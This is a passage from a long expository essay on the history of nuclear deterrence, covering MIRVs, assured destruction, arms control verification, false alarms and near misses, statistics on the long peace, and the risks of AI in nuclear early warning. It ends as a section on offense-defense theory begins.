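Schelling assumed that each missile could destroy at most one other missile. In the 1960s engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim them at different targets, a design called MIRV. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead again has a 0.8 chance of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, a country that fires everything destroys 800 enemy missiles and has none left, while its victim has 200. With three warheads per missile, it can aim two warheads at every silo using only 667 missiles. It keeps 333, and its victim has 40. With ten warheads per missile, the same attack uses 200 missiles and leaves the attacker with 800.

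Missiles with many warheads therefore increase the advantage of striking first, because each one is both a powerful weapon and a valuable target. In Schelling's game, they raise h. The effect is smaller when the missiles are on submarines, because an attacker can't aim at a submarine it can't find.

### Polaris and assured destruction

The first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in 1960. By 1967 the navy had 41 of these submarines, each with 16 missiles. Schelling thought the United States should want the Soviet Union to have such submarines too, because a Soviet government that did not fear a surprise attack would have less reason to launch one. He recommended searching hard for ways to detect submarines, in case the other side found one first, while hoping the search would fail.

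Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had to decide how many weapons were enough. He called his standard assured destruction, meaning a clear ability to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the policy gives the threshold as 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Pentagon analysts calculated what retaliation would do:

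| Warheads delivered, each equivalent to one megaton | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads would have added much less damage than the first, and further warheads even less. McNamara's threshold was a judgment, since nobody knew how much damage the Soviet leaders would find unacceptable. But it gave him an argument against building weapons without limit, because a force that could deliver a few hundred warheads after an attack was sufficient regardless of the size of the Soviet arsenal.

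The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared the costs of submarine-launched and silo-based missiles. For each thousand pounds of payload in the inventory, the submarine-launched Polaris cost $14.2 million over ten years, about three times as much as Minuteman, the main American silo-based missile, at $4.5 million. For each thousand pounds still usable for retaliation after a heavy Soviet attack, Polaris would cost $31.8 million, about half as much as Minuteman at $62 million.

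The Soviet Union acquired a comparable force later. McNamara estimated that in 1966 it had 310 to 364 intercontinental missiles to America's 934, and that more than a third of the Soviet launchers were unprotected. He expected it to have 630 to 900 protected launchers by 1971. He thought the Soviets were building smaller missiles in dispersed silos because they feared an American first strike, and he conceded that each side saw the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat.

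McNamara's own planning rule encouraged this. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* he said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case." When both sides plan this way, they worsen the security dilemma. In 1966, for instance, he considered that the Soviet Union might put six warheads on each of 150 large missiles by 1973. That would have given it 900 warheads, nearly one for each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. He recommended MIRVs for American missiles, although there was no sign yet that the Soviets were developing them.

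### Limiting defenses

One reason to build more warheads was that the other side might shoot some down. Missile defense is most useful to a country that has already struck first. In the earlier example, the victim began with 1,160 missiles and had 184 after the attack. Defenses that could stop 150 missiles would barely matter against the whole force, but they would stop most of the 184.

McNamara doubted that defenses could protect American cities for long. In his memorandum, he estimated that a system for 25 cities would add about $10 billion in development and investment costs, and that the Soviet Union could restore its ability to retaliate by adding 200 missiles for about the same sum. A system for 52 cities would add about $20 billion, and the Soviet response would again cost about as much. In 1967 he made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who at first could not see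 what was wrong with defending one's own people.

Formal talks began in 1969. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, the Soviet Union wanted to discuss only defenses, while the United States insisted that the talks also begin to address offensive weapons. In May 1972 the two countries signed an interim agreement on offensive weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

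The ABM Treaty barred either country from defending its whole territory against missiles. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States chose to protect silos. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

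The treaty left both populations exposed, so each side could more easily count on being able to retaliate, even if an attack had badly damaged its forces. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* notes that this would hold even if both sides had fewer offensive weapons. But the interim agreement limited missile launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, partly to overcome Soviet defenses, and it kept them after the treaty limited those defenses. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own.

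### Why retaliatory forces made a first strike less attractive

The retaliatory forces of 1972 had four properties that favored crisis stability, a state of affairs in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis:

- Enough weapons would survive an attack.
- Enough of those would get through to their targets.
- A country could be outnumbered and still deter, so it did not need parity.
- Its ability to retaliate would not lapse quickly.

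The last property depends on how fast an advantage can appear compared with how fast a rival can respond. In 1966 McNamara thought the United States might have only about three years' notice before the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs in large numbers, but new American missile submarines would have taken four or five years to arrive. The United States could accept that delay because its existing submarines were enough to deter an attack in the meantime. If its ability to retaliate had depended on weapons it had not yet built, each report of Soviet progress would have been a reason to consider striking first.

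Neither government fully accepted that it would always be vulnerable, and both kept trying to change that with better defenses or more accurate missiles. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that "the balance is not automatic," partly because weapons were changing so fast. The balance lasted because both countries kept spending on it and neither found a reliable way to detect all of the other's submarines.

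### Two poles and their blocs

This form of deterrence was mutual only between the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons by 1964, but their forces were much smaller. China had one submarine designed to carry ballistic missiles. McNamara noted that the submarine would need 40 to 45 days to get within range of the United States, which would give the US Navy time to sink it.

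Each superpower also led a bloc of allies, most of which relied on its weapons. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Western Europeans doubted that the United States would risk those cities for them. The United States responded by basing medium-range missiles in Europe, partly to give its allies some control over them. Wohlstetter objected that the missiles were close enough for the Soviet Union to destroy easily, and that they might not be fired at all if several governments had to agree first.

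Deterrence was simpler with only two main powers, because each could plan its forces mainly against the other. Schelling briefly considered how additional powers might change this. In his example, two watchmen patrolling the same building would be safer if both were slower to shoot, but neither could relax much if a burglar might also be inside. He also cited the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns, who had studied how a third country might start a war between two others with an attack that neither could trace.

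## 1955 to 2026: how nuclear rivals learned to see each other's weapons

In the 1950s the United States had to guess how many Soviet bombers and missiles could reach it. Foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and Western spies had almost no informants in its armed forces. Western observers often got their best view of a new weapon at a parade staged by the Soviet government.

### Two gaps that did not exist

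At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots probably flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand in different formations, and Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts assumed that more Bisons were out of service and put the total at up to 40. In March 1956, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, another heavy bomber. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

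The analysts admitted that they had too little intelligence on the future Soviet force to estimate it with confidence, so they reasoned from what Soviet leaders ought to want. Those leaders would need to destroy American nuclear forces, and their missiles were not ready, so the analysts expected them to build a great many bombers. British ministers had misjudged German shipbuilding in much the same way in 1909.

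The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. Flights that month photographed nine long-range bomber bases. *Metz, France*, a museum's account of the program, reports that none of the bases had any Bison bombers, although the US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. The White House could then refuse the Air Force's requests for more bombers.

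A second scare followed when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of missiles he did not have. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* also blames the scare on biased analysis, since each armed service helped write the estimates and knew a bigger Soviet threat would help its budget. The United States started or sped up about a dozen nuclear attack programs at once. More U-2 flights might have shown whether the missiles existed, but President Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests.

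Corona, the first American spy satellite program, succeeded in August 1960 on its fourteenth attempt. Its pictures were coarse but covered far more ground than a plane could. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel, told the CIA that senior Soviet generals thought their first intercontinental missile was a failure.

| Soviet weapon | Earlier American forecast | What better evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
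| Heavy bombers | 700 by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears in service |
| Intercontinental missiles | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 |

The September 1961 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), called this a "sharp downward revision." The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50 launchers. But the new evidence also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

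Missile sites were easy to recognize from above. They were fixed in place and looked like the ones at the Soviet test range, so analysts knew what to search for. The Soviets had put them in woods, which hid them from people on the ground but not from cameras overhead. A new site took well over a year to build, so the analysts expected to spot any large build-up before it was finished.

It is harder to say how much of the arms race came from ignorance. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis, but that the real Soviet surge in rocketry caused it. The agency was defending its own record, but later events partly support its argument. The American build-up continued even after better information had dispelled the missile gap, and five years later the United States had more than twice as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union.

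### From satellites to inspectors

The two 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) relied on "national technical means" to verify compliance, meaning each country's own satellites, radars and listening posts. The agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's systems or deliberately hiding weapons from them. Twelve years earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane for taking photographs much like those the satellites took.

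*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares SALT with a similar American proposal from 1964, which failed. It argues that SALT succeeded because satellites had removed the need for inspectors. But satellites also determined what the two countries could limit. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited silos and submarines, which were visible to satellites. It did not limit the warheads on each missile, because satellites could not detect them.

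The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Satellites were much less useful for monitoring these missiles because they were smaller and trucks could move them at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen secret work on radar and stealth aircraft.

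The treaty allowed more limited inspections. American inspectors watched the gate of one missile plant, at Votkinsk in Russia, which made the SS-25. The treaty permitted this missile, but it looked a lot like the banned SS-20. Inspectors X-rayed part of each missile through its canister, which showed them its type but not how it worked. The Soviets later complained that the images were a few centimeters larger than agreed.

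By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

### Why a safe level of checking may not exist

Coe and Vaynman argue that verification involves a trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but along the way they may learn things that would help in an attack. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other tries to find out. Slightly rewritten, the condition for the first state to keep its promise is

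δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, G is the cheat's gain from succeeding rather than being punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight given to next year, as in Fearon's condition. The left-hand side is the most a cheat could lose. A cheat loses the benefits of the deal if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become known.

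The table uses invented numbers, with S = 2, G = 6, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. We also assume that the inspected state can safely allow inspections with up to a 30 percent chance of catching it cheating. If inspections were more thorough, the other side would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal.

| Chance that a year of secret arming succeeds | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Is a deal possible? |
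|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | Yes, with detection between 16% and 30% |
| 20% | 43% | No |
| 30% | 78% | No |

The faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Past a certain speed, no level of inspection is both close enough to catch cheating and limited enough to keep the inspected state safe. Distrust alone would not prevent a deal, because if inspections revealed only cheating, even bitter enemies could agree to let each other inspect as closely as they liked.

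Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship being built. They failed to limit air forces, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors might have checked the factories, but Britain refused to let them in because it feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help against Germany.

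Iraq after 1991 is a more extreme case. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed inspectors at his palaces even after suspending the programs. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that verification matters only once both governments want a deal. The INF Treaty gives this some support. Soviet military secrets were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, but by 1987 the political leaders had decided that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence. What a government thinks it can safely reveal depends partly on how much it wants the agreement.

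### The secret Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded its biological weapons program until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs.

American intelligence had suspected Soviet work on anthrax and plague since at least the 1956 estimate, which also explained why that work would be hard to detect. Most biological agents do not keep for long, so a country would make them in its plants when it needed them. There might be no large stockpile to photograph, and satellite images could not show what was growing inside a fermentation tank.

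In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons program came out only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the program in 1992.

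Inspections might have caught it, but the trade-off applied here too. In their history of the program, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that the United States opposed stronger checks in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defenses against germ weapons. Governments also have good reasons to keep the civilian technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

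### What made missiles countable

Long-range missiles were easier to count than most weapons because they were large, were built at a few fixed sites, changed slowly and looked unlike anything in civilian use.

| Weapon | Size and sites | Speed of build-up | Civilian look-alike | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Huge, built in open shipyards | Years | None | Limits without inspections |
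| Missiles in silos, 1972 | Large, at fixed sites | More than a year for a site | None | Limits checked by satellite |
| Mobile missiles, 1987 | Smaller, made at a few plants, moved by truck | Slow to produce | None | Ban checked by inspectors |
| Military aircraft, 1920s and 1930s | Made in many factories | Fast, by converting civilian plants | Airliners | No agreement |
| Biological agents, 1972 | Microscopic, grown in ordinary-looking plants | Days or weeks | Vaccines and drugs | Unchecked ban, secretly broken |

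Some stages of building a weapon can be easier to detect than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that the plants that make nuclear explosive material are large, few and slow, whereas assembling that material into a bomb is a small job that could pass for ordinary explosives testing. AI software has almost none of the features that made missiles countable, and Hatz notes that it is hard to detect.

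### Visible numbers and hidden locations

A government that wants to deter an attack has to show its rival that it has enough weapons to retaliate while keeping the rival from finding them. In 1961 the Soviet Union managed neither. Washington learned from photographs how few launchers the Soviets had and where many of them stood, and the launchers had no protection. American analysts concluded in 1963 that the Soviets opposed inspections mainly because inspectors might identify targets.

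Submarines largely avoid this problem. A satellite can count them and their missile tubes in port, and then they disappear at sea. The START treaty of 1991 set up a similar system for missiles on trucks. Either country could ask to see the launchers at a base, and within twelve hours the other had to display them in the open with the garage roofs drawn back, after which it could move and hide them again.

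These arrangements work only if a country can count its rival's weapons without being able to track them. A sensor that continuously tracked every submarine and missile truck would give a perfect count, but it would also make a surprise attack much easier.

### What monitoring remains after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, years after the checking had ended.

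*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

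Each country still has its satellites, and a separate 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches did not expire with New START. But New START's ban on hiding weapons from satellites has lapsed, along with its inspections and data exchanges.

Satellites can still count silos and submarines, so a new missile gap on the scale of 1960 is unlikely. Warhead numbers are less certain, because a silo looks the same from space whether its missile carries one warhead or three. A country with 400 such silos might have 400 warheads in them or 1,200. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report, says that Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, has claimed the United States is ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles. Without inspections, Russian planners cannot easily check whether it has done so, and American planners have the same problem with Russia.

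## 1962 to 2026: how reliable nuclear deterrence has been

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence may be the reason, or the world may have been lucky. The near misses give some idea of how much luck was involved.

### How close the near misses came

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. American intelligence never detected the nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo.

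On the night of 27 October one of them, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it with searchlights and fired past it. In the National Security Archive's (2022) reconstruction, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. By Arkhipov's account, it became clear after a couple of minutes that the submarine was not under attack.

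The evidence for the torpedo order is second-hand. Arkhipov never confirmed it in public, and the submariners who did were not on the conning tower. But if they are right, the two governments' caution did little to help at that moment. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out by then, and they settled the crisis the next day.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the Pentagon's explanation. Within 60 seconds, officers noticed that satellites showed no launches and that radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the display. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

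Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but according to the Pentagon's account, no nuclear forces did. The Pentagon had a motive to reassure Carter, but its account dates from the month of the alarm and is probably the better evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers doubted the warning from the start because tensions with Moscow were low.

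Tensions were much higher on 26 September 1983, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite center, had about 23 minutes before the missiles would have arrived, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that he called it a false alarm in less than five minutes. He did so because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing, according to Physics Today. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, as RFE/RL explains.

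Many popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role by crediting him with preventing a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood above him, and Soviet plans called for retaliation only after warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. His judgment still mattered, since nobody knows how the general staff would have interpreted an alarm he had confirmed.

### Waltz's cautious leaders and Sagan's fallible organizations

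Kenneth Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan drew opposite lessons from this history. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make almost any government careful. Leaders planning a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, but a leader facing nuclear weapons doesn't need an exact calculation to see the danger, because even a few warheads that survived his attack could destroy his cities. Waltz therefore expected new nuclear powers to be as cautious as the old ones.

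Sagan replied that military organizations, rather than leaders, handle the weapons, and that these organizations follow routines, protect their own interests and are slow to learn from mistakes. He borrowed the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and that leave people little time to step in. Extra safeguards make such systems more complicated and can themselves cause accidents.

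Two American false alarms in June 1980 fit Sagan's argument very well. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs them from declassified records. NORAD constantly sent other command centers a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the lines worked. A faulty 47-cent chip inserted the digit 2 into these messages at random. False numbers first appeared at two command centers on 28 May, but they lasted only about six seconds and neither center raised an alert. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the bomber command's screen showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the command's duty controller had ordered crews to start their engines.

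NORAD repeatedly answered that its sensors detected nothing, but the alert took 33 minutes to end, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later, the false numbers reappeared while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The Joint Chiefs then told commanders not to move forces on such warnings without confirmation, according to a military history in the National Security Archive's collection.

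Waltz's defenders can answer that none of the false alarms led to a nuclear launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter to expect more false alerts but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. Those safeguards worked each time, but officers found it easier to dismiss the 1979 alarm because they did not expect a war. They might have been much slower to dismiss a similar one in October 1962.

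### Kargil in 1999 and the fighting of 2025

India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, are a case from outside the Cold War. In spring 1999 Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought to retake them with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government forbade its forces to cross the line. About a thousand soldiers died. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to withdraw the soldiers.

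Waltz concluded that deterrence limits the violence but does not firmly protect disputed land. Sagan emphasized that a few generals had planned the operation and expected Pakistan's nuclear weapons to shield it from a large Indian response. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, in which a small war looks safer the more confident leaders are that neither side will start a nuclear war. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton, later wrote that Pakistan had been preparing its nuclear missiles and that Sharif seemed not to know. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief at the time, denied it.

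In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Both sides used drones, missiles and aircraft, and India hit several air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May. One base was near the headquarters of the organization that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to decide whether a missile heading for that base carried a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) cites this war as an example of an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure, though India denied hitting a suspected weapons store.

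Both conflicts stayed short and limited, as Waltz would have predicted. But India went much further in 2025 than in 1999, so the limits were not fixed. Sagan's worry applies too, because in March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it might have reacted differently if this had happened on 9 May 2025.

Outside pressure also makes South Asia a weaker test of whether deterrence works by itself. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, credits American mediation with helping to contain the crises of 1999 and 2002. The United States also claimed a role in the 2025 ceasefire. Pakistan acknowledged that role, but India denied it. No stronger power exists to mediate a crisis among the United States, Russia and China.

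### What eighty quiet years can prove

If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 quiet years | Average wait for a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 45% | 100 years |
| 3% | 9% | 33 years |
| 5% | 2% | 20 years |

The absence of nuclear war since 1962 is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent and fairly good evidence against 3 percent. It is very weak evidence against 1 percent, which would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within a century. This record is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as with 1 percent, so it cannot show that the risk is negligible.

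Counting near misses does not change this by much. If there had been ten serious near misses, each with a one-in-ten chance of war, there would still have been a 35 percent chance that all ten ended peacefully.

Statisticians have also asked whether war in general became rarer after 1945. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzes 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, an apparent improvement.

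To test it, he kept the dates of all 95 wars and drew the size of each at random from the sizes of the real ones. The underlying danger never changed in these simulations, yet 62 percent of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as the postwar one. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so long lulls between them are normal. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to count as a break in the trend by the usual statistical standard. A few decades less would be enough if there were no large wars, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ruled that out.

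People have misread such lulls before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes a Victorian writer who thought wars were becoming rarer because, until the latest one broke out, "we had remained at peace for nearly forty years." He was describing the peace between 1815 and the Crimean War.

Other researchers do find a break. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that place a possible break around 1950. Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, found changes in battle deaths at 1913 and 1946, using data that also covers civil and colonial wars. Their method penalizes breaks far from dates the researcher considers plausible, and they chose 1914 and 1939. This choice is reasonable if the world wars were turning points, but it makes the result weaker evidence that they were.

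The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested several measures of war over two centuries and found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they become. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, in a century with 50 wars, there is a 13 percent chance that one will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle. But he found that fewer conflicts started after the Cold War. He also found that international orders mostly keep the peace among their members but make war between rival orders more likely.

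Steven Pinker, the psychologist whose book on the decline of violence Braumoeller was criticizing, told National Geographic that Braumoeller lumped minor shows of force together with serious wars. Reiter accepted Braumoeller's statistics but hoped that trade, mediation and international institutions were finally working. In 2020 he pointed to seventeen years with arguably no war between states, the longest such run since before Napoleon, but that run ended in 2022.

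None of these studies isolates the effect of nuclear weapons. They include wars such as the Iran-Iraq War, which nuclear deterrence was never supposed to prevent. The case for deterrence rests on a narrower record, in which nuclear powers have so far fought each other only on a limited scale. That record comes from only a few pairs of rivals.

### More accurate missiles and a third great arsenal

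The conditions behind that record are also changing. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that greater accuracy has made silos much easier to destroy. They estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017. At those rates, firing two warheads at each of 100 silos would have left about 83 intact in 1985 and about 4 in 2017. They also thought that better sensors were making mobile weapons easier to find. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Bracken expects AI to speed this up.

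A theoretical ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike does not make the strike tempting, because a leader would have to believe that everything would work the first time and that no submarine would survive to retaliate. But a rival that plans for the worst, as Robert McNamara did, may still respond to that ability by building more weapons.

China may have done this. It kept a small nuclear force for decades. The Pentagon estimated that it had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers found some 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs. The Chinese government has not explained the buildup in detail. It could be responding to the accuracy of American weapons and to American missile defenses, or trying to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan.

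When three powers have large arsenals, they cannot each match the combined arsenals of their rivals. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China together, and Russia insists on matching the United States and China together, both can succeed only if China has no weapons. With A, B and C as the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, the two conditions are A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C, and adding them gives 0 ≥ 2C.

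Second-strike capability is easier to achieve than parity, but three-way rivalry makes both harder. Suppose a country has 400 missiles in silos and needs 80 of them to survive an attack. If one rival aims a single warhead at each silo, with an 80 percent chance of destroying it, 80 missiles survive on average. If two rivals do this together, only 16 survive. Submarines are much less vulnerable to this problem, because a second rival that cannot find them adds no danger unless the two rivals pool what they know.

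American planners worry about a joint attack by Russia and China, which may be unlikely, and about a war with one of them that leaves the United States too few weapons to deter the other. Each of the three countries might therefore hold weapons in reserve, which its rivals could mistake for preparations to strike first.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

In September 2026 the Arms Control Association said the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to bring AI into both nuclear command and conventional forces. It warned that AI would leave less time for human judgment and that commanders might consider only the options a machine gives them. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. It considers keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on what that means or how to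 enforce it.

AI could also make early warning safer. A program that automatically compared every sensor might have spotted the contradictions of 1979 in seconds, leaving officers more time to think. Whether they would get that time depends on their orders, since a military that wants to act faster than its rival can set a shorter deadline for the decision.

Officers may also trust a more accurate warning system too much. Suppose a system examines 100 worrying signals a year and wrongly classifies one in 100 as an attack, and a real attack comes once a century. It will give about 100 false alarms for every true one. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 1,000, it will still give about ten false alarms for every true one, but only about one every ten years. Officers who have never seen the system make a mistake may be more inclined to believe an alarm, even though it is still very likely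 to be false.

Podvig doubts that human operators would be much of a safeguard, because the officers of June 1980 gave weight to a faulty display even though they had satellite and radar data that contradicted it. He asks what would have happened if the display had been an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment. Petrov could count the missiles and check the radar himself, but an officer whose screen combines the satellite, radar and intelligence reports may have no independent evidence to check.

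## Offense and defense: the theory since 1977 and the AI evidence of 2025 and 2026

An enemy can destroy a missile in a silo but has little hope of finding one on a submarine, so where a warhead is based can affect whether a rival is tempted to strike first. In the late 1970s scholars built a general theory of war on such differences. George Quester published *Offense and Defense in the International System* in 1977, and Jervis gave the theory its standard form a year later in his article on the security dilemma. The theory rests on the offense-defense balance, which is how costly a successful attack is compared with a successful defense.

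### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is more severe at some times than at others partly because the offense-defense balance varies. The balance raises two separate issues. Arms races depend on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. Crises depend on whether states do better to strike first or to wait, given the forces they already have. Technology and geography both affect the balance, and engineering can have the same effect as a natural barrier. Russia, for example, built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors', which made it harder for an invader to bring up supplies and for Russia to supply an army abroad.

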